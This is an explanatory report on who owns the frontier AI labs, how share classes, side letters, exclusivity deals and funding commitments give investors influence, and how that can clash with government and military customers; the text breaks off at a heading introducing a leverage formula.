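# When a frontier AI lab's investors and its government customers want different things

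## Who owns the frontier labs, and which governments are their customers?

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. As of December 2026, the best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the AI division of SpaceX, which was a separate company, xAI, until the two merged earlier in the year. Mistral, in Paris, is the leading European developer. Most of these companies take money from cloud providers, venture funds, foreign states or buyers of listed shares, and all of them have sold to governments, including militaries.

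A shareholder may press a lab to take a military contract that the lab's own rules forbid, or to stay away from a government whose conduct the shareholder objects to. A defence ministry may hesitate to put a model on a secret network when another state owns part of the company that built it. How much this matters depends on what each investor holds and how badly the lab needs the money.

### Why the labs need so much capital

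Training and running large models takes enormous computing power, which labs mostly rent or buy under multiyear contracts. OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which the journalist Ed Zitron made public, show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. Cape Fear Advisors point out in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that close to half of those costs went to Microsoft. Microsoft is also one of OpenAI's largest shareholders.

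Anthropic is in better financial shape but still needs capital. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the company's S-1, the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public. He counted $141 billion raised, $131 billion still in hand and roughly $800 billion of commitments to buy computing power. Cash flow was positive in the first half of 2026, so the pressure to raise money comes more from future computing bills, about six times the cash the company then held, than from present losses.

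A private company raises such sums by selling new shares in rounds, usually named by letter. One or more lead investors agree on a price with the company, and other investors join them. The price implies a post-money valuation, which is the value of the whole company including the new cash. Dividing the sum raised by that valuation gives the share of the company that the buyers receive. Anthropic (2026) reported that its Series H round in May 2026 raised $65 billion at a post-money valuation of $965 billion, so the buyers received about 6.7%. Shares held before the round then make up a smaller percentage of the company, an effect called dilution. OpenAI's March 2026 round raised $122 billion at a valuation of about $852 billion, according to the Daiwa Institute of Research in Tokyo (DIR, 2026). An earlier holder of 27% who bought nothing in that round would have dropped to about 23%.

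Some investors buy convertible notes, which are loans that can later be exchanged for shares. In April 2026, Amazon valued its Anthropic holding at $42.2 billion in notes and $32 billion in non-voting preferred stock (Nolan, 2026, *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*). In an initial public offering (IPO), anyone can buy shares. Anthropic's IPO raised about $93.5 billion in November 2026. At the same time, the company sold another $26.0 billion of stock privately to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC, most of which make chips or sell computing power.

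### Shares, votes and computing power

An ordinary share carries a claim on the company's value and a vote. Frontier labs have split the two. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists these classes of stock, among others:

- Class A, which the public buys, has one vote per share.
- Class N has the same economic rights and no vote, except where the law requires one. Its holders are mainly strategic investors, meaning investors that also do business with the lab.
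- Class F is a single share with no economic value and 50.1% of the votes on general matters. It belongs to a company that Anthropic's seven co-founders set up.
- Class T belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company, and generally lets them elect and remove a majority of the board.

The founders could therefore outvote all the public shareholders combined. Amazon has a claim on about a seventh of the company but ordinarily has no vote. OpenAI separates money from control differently. Its *Built to benefit everyone* explains that a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the for-profit company.

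Labs depend on some of their investors for computing power as well as capital, so shareholdings don't show the full relationship. Anthropic has committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over the next decade, and Amazon resells Anthropic's Claude models. Cloud marketplaces, where Amazon and its peers bill the customer and pass the money on after fees, brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). In the filing, Anthropic wrote that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". A supplier can be this important without owning any shares. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* mentions a reported contract under which Anthropic pays xAI, a direct rival, $1.25 billion a month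 for computing power.

### The owners in December 2026

The figures below come from different dates and are not equally certain. Anthropic's percentages are projections from its preliminary IPO terms. The company later sold more shares than those terms assumed, so the final stakes are probably a little lower. Microsoft's 27% stake in OpenAI comes from an October 2025 joint statement quoted by Sherwood News and predates the $122 billion round. The figure for SoftBank's stake is recent and comes from company disclosures in EconoTimes' *SoftBank Shares Tumble* (2026). The value of the OpenAI Foundation's holding is a year old and comes from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

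| Lab | Owner | Kind of owner | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit, controls the company | About $140bn in equity and $27bn in rights to shares, end of 2025 |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | Strategic | Roughly 27% in October 2025, before later dilution |
| OpenAI | SoftBank | Strategic (partner in the Stargate data-centre project) | About 13%, for $64.6bn invested |
| OpenAI | MGX (Abu Dhabi) | Sovereign | Undisclosed |
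| Anthropic | Amazon | Strategic | 14.7%, non-voting (projected) |
| Anthropic | Google | Strategic | 13.7%, non-voting (projected) |
| Anthropic | Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, TSMC | Strategic | Joined Google in the $26.0bn purchase of non-voting stock |
| Anthropic | MGX; GIC and Temasek (Singapore); Qatar Investment Authority | Sovereign | Undisclosed |
| Anthropic | Co-founders' company | Founders | 50.1% of general votes, no economic claim through that share |
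| SpaceX (AI division) | Elon Musk | Founder | Controlling shareholder |
| SpaceX (AI division) | MGX; Saudi, Qatari and Kuwaiti state funds | Sovereign | Undisclosed |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, a listed company | Parent | 100% |
| Mistral | ASML (Dutch maker of chip machinery) | Strategic | About 11% after the round of September 2025 |
| Mistral | Bpifrance (French state investment bank) | Sovereign | Undisclosed |

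None of the strategic investors in OpenAI or Anthropic has a controlling stake. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, suspects that they avoid taking control only because it would raise red flags, and interprets their stakes as hedges on the investors' own AI work. These are a columnist's inferences about motive, though the hedging explanation fits the fact that Google owns part of Anthropic while its parent, Alphabet, owns all of Google DeepMind.

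### MGX and the other sovereign investors

A sovereign investor is a fund or company through which a state buys stakes in businesses. MGX has the widest reach among the labs of any sovereign investor. Abu Dhabi launched it with two founding partners, the state fund Mubadala and the AI company G42. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi, chairs its board, according to *طحنون بن زايد يترأس الاجتماع الثالث لمجلس إدارة «إم جي إكس»* (2026), a report in the Emirati newspaper البيان. He is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, so he oversees both MGX's investments and a good part of the state's security policy.

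MGX has bought into three competing American labs in one year. It joined xAI's $20 billion round in January 2026, co-led Anthropic's $30 billion round in February and OpenAI's $122 billion round in March, and took part in Anthropic's Series H in May (Ya Libnan, *UAE's MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever*, 2026). It then bought more Anthropic shares in the IPO. An MGX spokesperson put the fund's unrealised profit on Anthropic at about $20 billion on the first day of trading (Varghese, *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*, 2026). The holding must be worth more than that, though MGX has not disclosed its size.

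The fund also has ties to the remaining labs. It has invested in Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of Google DeepMind, and is planning up to 3 gigawatts of computing capacity in France with Bpifrance and Mistral, which will get priority access. MGX invests other institutions' money as well as Abu Dhabi's. It closed a $49 billion fund in mid-2026 with contributions from other sovereign funds in the region, pension funds and large institutions, as 卜 reported in *阿布扎比MGX募资500亿美元，加码AI基础设施投资*.

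Singapore and Qatar have also backed Anthropic. GIC, which manages part of Singapore's reserves, co-led the February round, and both GIC and the state-owned investor Temasek were anchor buyers in the next, according to the advisory firm Aroko. Nolan lists Qatar's sovereign fund among the backers without giving an amount. Wallstreetcn reported in June 2026 that Saudi, Qatari and Kuwaiti sovereign funds had put billions of dollars into SpaceX's IPO.

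Aroko's analysts found no frontier lab that had given a sovereign investor a board seat or a special right of control. That seems correct on the public record, but the record is unlikely to include side letters, which give one investor terms the others lack and are usually private.

Anthropic argued in a May 2026 policy paper that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments in AI. Biddle (2026) objected in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* that the paper left out Abu Dhabi, an authoritarian monarchy that owns part of the company. The objection shows an awkward inconsistency, but it does not show that Abu Dhabi influenced the paper, which was aimed mainly at the Chinese government.

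### The government customers

The best-documented government customer is the US Department of Defense. In July 2025 it signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The terms stayed secret until The Intercept sued for the records and received more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses including warfighting, logistics and intelligence. All four agreements also go beyond a software sale by providing for the company and the department to share information with each other.

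The prototypes became the basis for tools that the Pentagon now runs on its classified networks. The released papers include OpenAI's contract for such a network, and by Aroko's count, the Pentagon had signed agreements of this type with eight AI companies by mid-2026. Anthropic and the Pentagon had meanwhile fallen out over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which can bar a supplier from defence contracts. In Europe, the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral in January 2026. France is therefore a customer of Mistral as well as a part-owner, through Bpifrance.

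The 2025 contracts are small compared with the labs' total revenue. The full $200 million, a ceiling the department may never reach, equals about 1.5% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. It is 0.4% of OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of September 2026, which Varghese's newspaper, Gulf News, put at roughly $50 billion. It is also about 4% of Anthropic's reported revenue of $4.8 billion for the first quarter of 2026 alone.

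These comparisons exclude the later classified work, purchases by other agencies and other countries, and anything governments buy through cloud marketplaces. SpaceX is an exception because it earns billions of dollars from launches and satellite services for NASA and the Pentagon, regardless of what its AI division sells.

A dispute with a government can also cost a lab far more than the contract at stake. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that government attitudes might hurt its relations with customers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). The newspaper adds that companies routinely include warnings about policy changes, so the passage is not a forecast. Still, shareholders who are unconcerned about losing a $200 million contract may worry a great deal that corporate customers would leave too.

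### Four kinds of conflict

Investors and governments can collide over a lab in four ways.

1. Investors want the lab to accept a government's terms. When the Pentagon turned against Anthropic in 2026, every shareholder had a financial reason to hope for a settlement.
2. Investors want the lab to avoid a government. Storebrand, a Norwegian asset manager, sold its shares in the data-analysis company Palantir in 2024 over Palantir's work for Israel.
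3. A government distrusts the investors. US senators have raised questions about links between China and G42, one of MGX's founding partners.
4. The government is itself an investor. OpenAI floated the idea in July 2026 of giving 5% of its equity to a US public fund, a month after Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a far larger public stake, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

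Distrust of investors is the hardest of these to judge from outside, because it can rest on what an owner might do. Elly Rostoum of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) argues that the United States is handing part of its military technology to firms that depend on global investors, whose ultimate identity is often hard to trace. She gives no example of an investor steering a lab's military work, but a security agency may well act on exposure to such investors alone.

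A single holding can also create more than one conflict. Like any shareholder, MGX profits when Anthropic wins government business, so it has a reason to favour a deal with the Pentagon, but its stake could give the Pentagon a reason to refuse one.

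## What can an investor's contract require of a lab, and has one ever limited its government sales?

Contracts give an investor the most definite ways to influence whether a lab pursues or refuses a government customer. A contract can let the investor block a decision, hear about it early, withhold money or require that sales go through the investor's own business.

One investor's contract did limit a frontier lab's government sales. For years, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft let outside developers reach OpenAI's models only through Azure, Microsoft's cloud. That restricted where a government could use the models. The two companies announced no term that barred OpenAI from selling to a particular government.

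### Charters, side letters and other documents

A company's charter creates its classes of shares and sets their voting rights. It may also contain protective provisions, which require the consent of a particular class of investors for decisions such as selling the company or issuing shares that rank ahead of theirs. Anyone can order a copy of a Delaware company's charter from the state, so charters are the easiest of these documents to check.

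The investors' rights agreement is a contract that many shareholders sign together. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the trade body for American venture funds, publishes a template. NVCA's *Investors' Rights Agreement* (2024) lists the most common subjects: information rights, registration rights (which let investors have their shares registered for public sale), the right to buy into later rounds, and promises about the company's conduct after the deal closes. NVCA's updated template (2025) has an optional definition of the Defense Production Act, the law under which the US government's foreign-investment committee, CFIUS, can restrict what a foreign investor receives.

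The most familiar side letter in venture capital is the management rights letter. In it, the company gives a fund the right to consult its managers, inspect its books and, if the fund has no director on the board, address the board. Funds that take pension money often ask for one because US pension rules can require them to show that they have a say in how the companies they invest in operate.

Strategic investors also sign commercial contracts covering computing power, chips or the resale of models, and these can constrain a company more than a shareholding does. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, compares Anthropic's non-voting stock with Microsoft's rescue of Apple in 1997. Microsoft bought $150 million of non-voting Apple shares, and under the accompanying agreement Apple made Internet Explorer the default browser on the Mac,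 which Microsoft could not have demanded through the shares alone.

A veto can also sit in a contract outside the charter. In February 2024 a Delaware judge struck down a contract that required the investment bank Moelis to get its founder's approval for a long list of board decisions, reasoning that such sweeping limits belonged in the charter. Within months the state legislature changed the law to let Delaware companies grant approval rights to a shareholder by contract. An investor could therefore have a say over a lab's customers that does not appear in the lab's public charter.

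### How each right could affect a government sale

Ordinary vetoes protect the value of the investor's shares and would not cover a sale to a ministry. But venture agreements often also require the approval of a director chosen by the investors before the company enters a new line of business, licenses important technology outside the ordinary course or signs a large strategic partnership. A lab's first defence contract might count as a new line of business, and giving an intelligence agency a copy of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) might count as a licence outside the ordinary course. A lab that already sells to several ministries would have a good argument that one more is ordinary business, so this kind of veto is strongest before the first contract.

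A board seat gives an investor a vote on large contracts, if those come to the board. Directors owe a legal duty to the company and its shareholders as a whole, so a state fund's nominee could not properly oppose a contract just because that state disliked the customer. A board observer has no vote but attends meetings and receives the papers. Microsoft took an observer's seat at OpenAI after the boardroom crisis of November 2023 and gave it up in July 2024, while competition authorities were looking into the partnership. An observer could learn about a planned military contract months before the public. However, boards can usually ask observers to leave for sensitive items, and a classified contract may require them to do so.

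Information rights normally let an investor see a lab's accounts and budgets, and sometimes inspect its records. They don't let the investor stop a sale, though a sovereign investor could learn from them that a rival state is becoming a large customer. Labs attach conditions to this access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that investors would lose access to confidential information if they made non-passive investments in its competitors. Several sovereign funds own stakes in more than one lab, so the definition of "non-passive" could matter a good deal to them.

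Cloud companies can see much of this without relying on shareholder rights. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that the cloud companies that resell Claude can see its prices and commercial terms on their own platforms. When an agency buys Claude through Amazon, Amazon sends the bill, so it knows who the agency is and what the agency pays.

A consultation right requires a lab to ask for an investor's view before it signs a government contract. The lab may ignore the answer, but asking early gives the investor time to threaten to stay out of the next funding round or to offer to help the lab meet the government's technical demands.

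Exclusivity can limit government sales more directly. If a lab may host or sell its models only through one partner, a government that cannot use that partner cannot buy them, even if the lab wants to sell. The partner can also block a sale by refusing the customer.

Under milestone-based funding, an investor releases money in steps as the lab reaches targets. Revenue targets give a lab a reason to accept any large customer, including governments, and to avoid quarrels that might scare customers off. A target for installed chips doesn't have this effect, because the chips count toward it whoever uses them.

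### Anthropic's contracts with its investors

Most of these documents stay private until a lab lists its shares. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes the 33 exhibits Anthropic filed with its IPO registration in October 2026. They include the charter, the investors' rights agreement, a stockholders' agreement and five financing agreements with Amazon Web Services, Broadcom and Google. Two others are irrevocable proxies that let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, vote the shares of two charities, so contracts can evidently take influence away from a shareholder as well as grant it.

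Amazon's and Google's Class N stock carries a vote only where the law requires one. In Delaware that mainly means charter amendments that would make the class's own rights worse, so Amazon would not get a vote on a Pentagon contract. Holders of ordinary shares would not get one either, because managers and the board choose customers. Class N holders do give up a vote for directors, but the founders' special share outweighs everyone else in that election's general vote.

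Class N shares generally regain the vote when their holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, because they become Class A stock, according to Anthropic's filing. The seven suppliers that bought $26.0 billion of stock alongside the IPO did not have to sign a lock-up, the usual promise to hold shares for some months afterwards, according to Cape Fear Advisors. But their shares are restricted securities, so US law still limits how soon they can resell them to the public.

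The financing agreements contain more that could bear on a lab's conduct. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, sets out the terms for Google and Amazon, and other accounts of the filing supply those for AMD and Broadcom:

- Google bought about $10 billion of non-voting preferred shares under an agreement signed in March 2026 and promised up to $20 billion more, which Anthropic can request until December 2030. Access depends on conditions in certain computing contracts with third parties and on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months. Google can defer the money that depends on revenue.
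- Amazon bought about $5 billion of the same shares under an April agreement and promised up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity.
- AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic receives its chips and puts them to work.
- Broadcom committed $42 billion in loans that Anthropic can use only to pay rent on equipment leased from Broadcom. The interest rate is 9%, rising to 13% on loans issued during what the contract calls a Breach Period.

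In April, Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) had put the conditional part of Google's investment at $30 billion, $10 billion more than Zinner found in the filing. Neither account explains the difference.

Anthropic then received some of the money early, through its IPO. Google's $10 billion purchase in November counted toward the amount it had promised and left $10 billion to draw (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). AMD paid $2.5 billion at the same time, which left up to another $2.5 billion. Anthropic no longer has to meet any condition to keep the combined $12.5 billion, so less of its funding now depends on the targets than in October.

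Of the four arrangements, only Google's has a revenue test, and it is the one a government dispute is most likely to affect. Losing a defence contract worth at most $200 million would make little difference to Anthropic's revenue, which it reported as $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, but losing corporate customers over the dispute might make a larger one. Anthropic says it has historically exceeded the revenue targets, but the figures are redacted, so outsiders cannot work out how much revenue it could lose before Google gained the right to wait.

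Other terms make it expensive for Anthropic to leave an investor. It must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. It can end either agreement only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. If Google or Amazon objected to a government customer, Anthropic could sell to that customer anyway but would still owe the money. These spending terms do not let the supplier choose Anthropic's customers, however. Zinner similarly writes that the existence of suppliers' contractual rights in general does not show that a supplier has used them to press Anthropic.

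### What the filing leaves out

Anthropic blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements. According to Rijo, the missing items include chip prices, some of the prices at which loans convert into shares, the revenue targets tied to further funding from Google, and the capacity units used in Amazon's milestones. Federal rules let a company leave out information it treats as private or confidential if that information is not material, which roughly means that a reasonable investor would not consider it important.

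That second condition helps in judging what the gaps might hide. A clause that kept Anthropic from selling to the US government or a large allied one would be hard to call unimportant to investors. A promise to consult Google before signing with some smaller government would be easier to leave out. The company makes the first judgement itself, although officials at the Securities and Exchange Commission can ask to see the full text.

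The filing's layout also makes the largest investors harder to notice. US companies have to list their principal shareholders and their dealings with related parties, but Anthropic's lists cover holders of voting securities, and Amazon and Google hold non-voting stock. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that, as a result, the company's biggest relationships fall outside the sections meant to show related parties. A reader has to piece them together from the risk factors, the financing notes and the exhibits.

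The analysts also compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' 2026 filings. Both sides named only four of the eighteen ties the analysts counted. Alphabet, Google's parent, reported a $20 billion commitment to "a private company" without naming it. Leaving out the name is lawful and probably routine, since $20 billion is a modest sum for Alphabet. But anyone who looks for an investor's contract in the investor's own filings may miss it.

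### Why Amazon can own 14.6% under a 12% cap

Anthropic's agreements cap Amazon's ownership at 12% and Google's at 14.99%. The preliminary prospectus projected a 14.7% stake for Amazon, and the final one put it at 14.6%. Amazon's published stake can exceed its cap because the cap limits how many of Amazon's loans can turn into shares at a given moment, and because the cap seems to use a larger count of Anthropic's shares than the published percentage does.

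Amazon lent Anthropic $6.2 billion through notes that can convert into about 1.84 billion shares. Anthropic issued 293 million of those shares at the IPO. The remaining 1.55 billion stayed unissued, under what the contract calls rollover notes. These notes convert at the end of each quarter if there is room under the cap, and Anthropic repays any that are left at maturity. Amazon can choose to take that repayment as a reduction in what it owes Anthropic under other contracts.

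Cape Fear Advisors give the share counts to the last digit, which makes it possible to test different readings of the cap:

| What counts as the whole company | Total shares | Amazon's shares | Amazon's percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares outstanding after the IPO and private sale | 13.22bn | 1.94bn | 14.6% |
| The same, plus the extra shares the underwriters bought | 13.37bn | 1.94bn | 14.5% |
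| The total at which Amazon's holding would equal 12% | 16.14bn | 1.94bn | 12.0% |
| Shares outstanding if all of Amazon's notes converted | 14.77bn | 3.48bn | 23.6% |

The 16.14 billion figure is an inference, which assumes that Amazon's notes converted until they reached the cap and then stopped. Amazon already had about 1.64 billion shares, or 12.7% of the company, before any of the notes converted. If the cap applied to shares outstanding, which is the simpler reading, none of the notes could have converted, but some converted into 293 million shares.

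A total near 16 billion is plausible if the contract also counts some shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued, such as employees' options. Cape Fear Advisors counts every share the company could still issue and gets 18.14 billion, or about 16.6 billion without Amazon's remaining notes. The implied total is a little below the 16.6 billion figure, so the contract probably excludes some of the promised shares.

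Google's cap worked in a similar way. EconoTimes reported that if buying shares at the IPO had taken Google over the limit, its agreement would have reduced the purchase and a rollover note would have covered the rest. Google ended up with a 13.4% stake.

The caps don't protect Anthropic, because each investor can waive its own. Amazon decided not to. The companies may want to stay below some accounting or regulatory threshold, but the published descriptions give no reason. Converting all its notes would not give Amazon a vote, but it would raise the value of Amazon's shares from about $161 billion to about $289 billion at the IPO price of $83. Amazon already bears the gains and losses on the unconverted notes, so a 1% fall in Anthropic's share price costs it almost $3 billion on paper, many times the value of the Pentagon agreement.

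### What the competition authorities found

Regulators have seen more of these contracts than the public has. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships. A year later, its staff reported that the cloud companies had obtained varying degrees of consultation, control and exclusivity rights over the labs, as well as equity and a share of revenue. The labs had also agreed to spend much of the money they received on their investors' clouds.

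The staff were concerned about competition. They warned that such terms could make it harder for a lab to change cloud provider, affect other developers' access to computing power and skilled engineers, and give the investor sensitive technical and business information. The report is good evidence that investors in frontier labs hold contractual control rights. It describes many of these rights in general terms to protect trade secrets, and it did not set out to examine whether any concerned government customers. Lina Khan, who led the FTC when it opened the inquiry, said in November 2026 that Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators, Lichtenberg reports. Khan was making a judgement about incentives and did not point to a decision that an investor had changed.

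The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) applied a test that comes closer to the question of who can steer a lab. British merger law can apply once one company gains "material influence" over another's policy, which may happen with far less than half the votes. The CMA looks at shareholdings, board representation and commercial dependence together. It reached these decisions:

- In May 2024 it concluded that Microsoft's small investment in Mistral gave it no material influence.
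- In September 2024 it closed its review of Amazon and Anthropic because Anthropic's business in the UK was too small for the merger rules to apply. It did not need to decide whether Amazon had influence.
- In November 2024 it found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic.
- In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not moved from there to actual control. With no new change of control, it had no merger to review.

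The OpenAI decision is the most informative because the CMA had access to internal documents and decided that a minority investor, Microsoft, could shape a frontier lab's policy. But material influence means only the ability to do this, so the CMA did not have to show that Microsoft had used it to affect a sale to any government. The findings on Anthropic are also old, given how fast the company has changed. Amazon has now invested about $18 billion and Google about $33 billion, much of it after the CMA finished its work.

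### How Microsoft's exclusivity affected OpenAI's sales

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. Microsoft invested much more in January 2023 and began selling OpenAI's models to its Azure customers. The contracts are mostly private, so the history below relies on what the companies announced.

Many of the terms concern the application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's own software send requests to a model. An agency usually needs the API to build a model into its systems, though a finished product such as ChatGPT is enough if its staff only want to type questions.

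| Date | What had to run on Azure | US national security agencies | Other government customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to January 2025 | All of OpenAI's computing, API included | API on Azure only | API on Azure only |
| January 2025 | The API; Microsoft had first refusal on new computing capacity | API on Azure only | API on Azure only |
| October 2025 | The API, except for US national security customers | API on any cloud | API on Azure only; products such as ChatGPT on any cloud |
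| February 2026 | As in October, with the API described as "stateless" | API on any cloud | Stateless API on Azure only |
| April 2026 | Nothing exclusively; new products normally appear on Azure first | All products on any cloud | All products on any cloud |

The original exclusivity let Microsoft bring OpenAI's models into government, in some respects further than OpenAI's own rules allowed. Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned military uses. The Intercept reported that Microsoft had nevertheless suggested in an October 2023 presentation to the Pentagon that the military could use DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, to help train battlefield software. OpenAI said it had no part in the pitch. Microsoft was selling under its own terms. In May 2024, it also made a version of GPT-4 available to US intelligence agencies on a cloud cut off from the internet. An investor with resale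 rights can offer a lab's technology to customers that the lab has not approached or has ruled out.

The difficulty arose with agencies that used another cloud. In 2022 the Pentagon had divided its main cloud contract among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. An office that kept its secret data with Amazon could not call OpenAI's API there. It had to move the data to Azure, set up a second system or choose a different model. OpenAI risked losing sales to Anthropic, whose models were already available on Amazon's cloud.

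In October 2025, as part of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that OpenAI could provide the API to US national security customers on any cloud. This is the only version of their agreement that explicitly distinguished between types of customer, and it loosened the restriction for one of them. A civilian US agency or an allied defence ministry still had to use the API through Azure. The companies did not publish their reason for the exception, but the most likely one is demand from agencies on other clouds. In the same agreement, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing capacity, and OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

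The joint statement of February 2026 came on the day Amazon announced an investment of up to $50 billion in OpenAI. Amazon was also going to host a new OpenAI service that keeps track of context between requests. Microsoft and OpenAI said in the statement that their own terms had not changed, and that Azure remained the exclusive home of the stateless API, which handles each request separately. A government outside the national security exception could thus expect to find some OpenAI technology on Amazon's cloud, but not the stateless API. Two investors now had commercial claims on the same lab, and the boundary between them depended on whether a service kept context, a distinction few government buyers would have thought about.

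The exclusivity ended two months later. Under the April 2026 amendment, OpenAI can offer all its products on any cloud, and Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology, which runs until 2032, is no longer exclusive. New products still go to Azure first unless Microsoft cannot or chooses not to support them.

The limit always concerned how OpenAI reached its customers, but in practice such a limit can exclude some customers altogether. A government that barred its ministries from using Azure for sensitive data, perhaps because it wanted a cloud outside the reach of American law, could not have used the API for that data. The exclusive partner may also have its own objections to a customer. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry after press reports that the military was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure. At that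 time, a customer that lost access to Azure could not get OpenAI's API on any other cloud, so Microsoft could have achieved much the same result as a veto over OpenAI's customers by refusing to serve them itself.

It is unknown how many government sales OpenAI lost this way. The companies mentioned none in their announcements, but they exempted national security agencies from the rule six months before dropping it for everyone, which suggests that at least some of those agencies wanted to buy and could not do so conveniently.

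### Has a sovereign investor's side letter named governments?

A state fund could in principle use a side letter to stop a lab from supplying a hostile government, or to secure favourable access for its own. When state investors put money into private funds, they often use side letters to preserve their legal immunities or to stay out of investments that their own rules forbid. A promise about which governments a company may supply would go well beyond those terms.

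Rijo's list of Anthropic's published contracts includes no side letter with MGX of Abu Dhabi, Singapore's GIC and Temasek, or the Qatar Investment Authority. The financing agreements on the list are with suppliers. Public announcements don't show whether such side letters exist, since they mostly report who bought and at what price. GIC (2026), for example, named itself and five other investors as co-leaders of Anthropic's Series H round. Aroko also found that no lab had given a sovereign investor a board seat or special control right, but that finding, like Rijo's list, depends on what the parties chose to make public.

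So there is no documented case here of a sovereign investor's side letter that names governments a lab may or may not serve. How much that tells us depends on how often such letters become public. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a particular fund has one. If one in ten such letters became public, not seeing one should lower that estimate only to about 18%. If nine in ten did, the estimate should fall to about 2%. These numbers are illustrative, but OpenAI is clearly closer to the one-in-ten case, because it is still a private company and nothing obliges it to publish agreements with its shareholders.

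The lack of any disclosed limit is stronger evidence in Anthropic's case, because a company going public has to file its material contracts, and an agreement that closed off an important government market would be difficult to leave out. A limit could still have gone undisclosed. Anthropic could have judged a narrower promise immaterial. Investors' special rights often lapse when a company lists, so an older letter granting them might have expired before the filing rules applied. An informal understanding would leave no contract to file.

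Stronger evidence would have to come from someone with the power to demand private documents, as the FTC did for the cloud partnerships. A national security review of a foreign investment could also uncover a side letter, but the United States keeps those reviews confidential.

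## How can an investor without votes influence a lab's policy?

An investor with no vote, board seat or contractual veto can still influence a lab that expects to ask it for more money. Without being told, managers who want the next investment can work out which decisions would put it at risk. The investor cannot enforce its expectations by contract, but it can withhold later money, supplies or goodwill.

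That makes the influence easy to allege but hard to prove. Anthropic's search for money in the Gulf is a good test case because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the pressure himself in a message to staff that leaked in July 2025.

### From a funding need to a policy change

The influence works in four steps:

1. The lab expects to need more capital or computing power than its sales will pay for.
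2. A particular investor could supply a good deal of it but has no obligation to.
3. The lab's managers form a view of what would annoy that investor. If it is a state fund, they can follow its government's foreign policy in the newspapers.
4. They adjust. They might drop a bid or leave a country's name out of a policy paper, without having heard a word from the investor.

The political scientist Carl Friedrich called this the rule of anticipated reactions. Because the investor never makes a request, there is no record of one, and outsiders see only the lab's decision. But any of the steps can fail. A lab with plenty of cash has little reason to guess what an investor wants, and managers may guess wrongly about an investor that only wants a profit.

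*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, describes two ways unhappy customers or members can put pressure on an organisation: leaving ("exit") and staying to complain ("voice"). Complaints carry more weight when the organisation believes the complainer might leave. Holders of non-voting stock have little formal voice, so their influence depends mostly on exit. Selling shares in a private lab is often difficult and only moves them to another owner, so the form of exit that hurts the lab is refusing to buy in the next funding round.

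In papers from 1986 and 1990, the economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore explained that a contract does not settle who has power, because no contract can cover every situation. They used the term "residual control" for the right to decide whatever a contract leaves open. Whoever holds that right can bargain for something in return.

A lab's board usually decides which governments to serve, while the investor decides whether to join the next funding round, unless it has already promised to. Each controls a decision that the other cares about, and they can trade favours without a written agreement. This idea comes from work mainly about the ownership of assets such as factories, but it extends to a lab's funding. A firm commitment weakens the investor's bargaining position. For example, once Google had paid for its $10 billion of Anthropic stock in November 2026, it could no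 longer threaten to withhold that money.

### A rough formula for leverage

A simple formula gives the most that a lab should be willing to lose to keep an investor:

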